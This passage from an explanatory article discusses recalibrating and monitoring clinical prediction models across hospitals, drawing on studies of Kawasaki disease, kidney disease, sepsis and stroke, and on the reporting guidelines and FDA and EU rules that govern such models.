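At a second hospital, in Fuzhou, 9.7% of the children had large aneurysms, four times the proportion in Suzhou. The uncorrected model had an O/E ratio of 0.21 there and a slope of 0.72. With the Suzhou intercept, it would presumably have predicted risks several times too low, so the team reset the intercept again. They could not explain why large aneurysms were so much more common in Fuzhou, but they mention later diagnosis as a possibility. If that is the reason, the Fuzhou correction will no longer be accurate once diagnosis improves.

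A study can also reach its calculated sample size and still be imprecise, because that size depends on the precision the researcher requests. The Fuzhou team used the same software as Riley and colleagues and got a minimum of 330 children with 33 events. They had 443 children with 43 events, yet the confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.35 to 1.09. Its width of 0.74 is more than twice the 0.3 that Riley and colleagues aimed for in the Covid-19 example.

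### What 100 and 500 local patients can do

Ebrahim's simulation, preregistered on 8 October 2026, gives the clearest evidence on how much local data a correction needs. It compared penalised logistic regression with three tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on simulated tables. Such a model takes a hospital's patient table as a prompt and returns a risk for each new patient without any fitting. Developers hope this will give good predictions from small samples. Because Ebrahim simulated the patients, he knew each one's true risk and could measure calibration without the noise of yes-or-no outcomes. He then tested the models on real clinical data.

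The table shows the average distance between predicted and true risks, in percentage points. The last two rows use real patients, whose true risks are unknown, so their outcomes were used instead.

| Setting | Local patients used to recalibrate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression built on 200 patients, event rate 3% | 500 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Foundation model TabPFN-3.5 built on 500 patients, event rate 10% | 100 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
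| Stroke trial, event rate 80% in the original patients and 55% in the new ones | 500 | 20 to 22 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Sepsis, event rate 4.9% in the original patients and 19% in the new ones | 500 | 12 to 14 | 2.5 to 3.3 |

With only 100 local patients, every recalibration method Ebrahim tried worsened the models built on 500 patients. With 500 local patients, correcting the intercept alone or the intercept and slope together (logistic recalibration) helped those models a little or did no harm, and helped a lot where the original model was poor. Isotonic regression was the worst method at both sample sizes. When the original models had been built on 3,000 patients from the same population, recalibrating on 500 raised the error by 0.4 to 1.1 points for most models.

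Correcting a model with local data removes existing error but adds new error, because the local sample is subject to chance variation. A hundred patients with an event rate of 10% supply about ten events, too few to improve a model that is off by only 1 or 2 percentage points. In the stroke and sepsis data, the odds were wrong by a factor of roughly three to five, and removing that error improved the predictions far more than the added noise harmed them. The correction still helped with 100 patients, though less than with 500. A hospital should therefore compare the size of the model's error with the uncertainty in its own data before correcting the model.

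Foundation models did not protect against a change in the event rate. Their errors in the stroke and sepsis data were about as large as those of logistic regression, and close to the size calculated from the formula for a prevalence shift. Their advantage was mainly in very small samples. One of them, TabICLv2, has a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim switched it off, the share of 3,000-patient samples that gave acceptable calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71% at an event rate of 10%. Hospitals that install such software need to know its settings as well as its version.

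Ebrahim also tried an automatic rule that recalibrates a model when a statistical test finds a wrong intercept or slope, then flags the model if a second test still finds a problem. About 87% of the flagged models were inadequate, but among models that had needed recalibration and were not flagged afterward, only about half were adequately calibrated.

### A perfect recalibration that did not transfer

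Eniolade's study of chronic kidney disease is an extreme case of trusting a correction made at the original site. He developed five models using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, of whom 62.5% had the disease. All five ranked every patient correctly in a test set of 61. After isotonic regression on another 60 patients, the random forest's average calibration error was 0.000.

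He then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had kidney disease. The random forest's error rose to 0.753. A model that gave every patient a risk of 100% would have had an error of 0.763, so the random forest must have given nearly all of them a risk close to 100%.

Eniolade names the difference in event rate as the most direct cause, but it cannot account for most of the error. Correcting for the event rates would lower a displayed risk of 99% only to about 95%. The random forest's AUROC in Boston was 0.51, no better than guessing. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, and he had filled them with typical values from India. Recalibration cannot fix predictions that are unrelated to the disease, so the best it could do is give every patient a risk of about 24%.

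Eniolade presents the Boston data, a free demonstration set, as an illustration, not an estimate of how the models would perform in a clinic. The point about the internal result does not need that caveat, because sixty patients from the same hospital can show only that a correction suits that hospital.

### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes its silent trial can still drift, so the hospital has to keep checking its calibration. It can track the O/E ratio, but small numbers of events make drift slow to detect. On a ward with 100 patients a month and a true event rate of 10%, a perfectly calibrated model's monthly ratio would usually fall between 0.4 and 1.6. Over a year, it would usually fall between about 0.8 and 1.2. Outcomes also take time to occur, so this method cannot monitor predictions of ten-year heart risk.

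In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues looked for drift without waiting for outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones, and raised an alarm if they differed by more than chance would explain. After an alarm, they retrained the model on recent patients.

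The detector did not always find shifts where one might expect them. It found none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. It did find one at another hospital when staff changed how many of two other blood tests they ordered, and the model's ranking then became worse for some groups, including patients with lung disease. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it did find one for April 2020. Retraining after the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals.

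Subasri and colleagues report that their updated model had an AUROC 0.44 higher than the unchanged one during the pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results, because it means the unchanged model's AUROC was 0.56 or lower, close to guessing. They also did not measure calibration, although they gave deaths extra weight in training, which tends to push predicted risks too high, as it did in the Kawasaki model. The study is therefore better evidence for their method of detecting change than for the updated model's predicted risks.

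A detector of this kind also misses changes in how often similar patients have the outcome, because it responds only to changes in the patients' data. If heart surgery becomes safer while the patients stay the same, the predictions do not change and the detector raises no alarm, even though every predicted risk is now too high. A hospital needs outcome data to find that error.

Once clinicians act on the model, the outcomes of treated patients no longer show the risk the model was built to predict. Patients below the treatment threshold are more informative, as long as clinicians leave them untreated. If their event rate rises above the threshold, the model is missing people who need treatment, and the hospital can see this without correcting for treatment. No such simple check exists for patients above the threshold. The hospital has good reason to keep the data from the silent trial, because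 that is the last time it can observe these patients without the model's influence.

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) proposes that health systems prepare for drift in advance as well as react to it. Few seem to have documented doing so. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for clear ownership of models and rules on when to withdraw them, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, change or retire the models they use.

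### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Under the 2015 TRIPOD reporting guideline, researchers should report calibration and explain how they chose their sample size. Its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI, also covers machine learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias, call for discrimination, calibration and decision curves together.

TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers should report, and PROBAST+AI covers how to judge a study. Neither sets a level of calibration that a model must reach before doctors use it. Zhang and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and rated their own statistical analysis as having a low risk of bias under PROBAST+AI, although they had fitted and checked the new intercept on the same children. Readers still have to check how researchers obtained a good observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio.

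The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises software that counts as a medical device, but authorisation is weak evidence of how a model will perform at a particular hospital. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness and only 2.5% could be linked to a registered prospective trial. Device rules can apply even before launch. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) explains that a US ethics board reviewing a silent trial has to decide whether the software is a medical device and therefore subject to further oversight.

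Recalibration raises a legal question because it changes a product that a regulator has already authorised. Subasri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the rules did not clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation. FDA guidance from December 2024 partly addresses this by letting a manufacturer describe planned changes in its original application and make them later without applying again. Such a plan could include recalibration to local data.

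The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and their instructions for use to state the measures of accuracy. It does not mention calibration, so a manufacturer that reported only an AUROC might well satisfy its wording.
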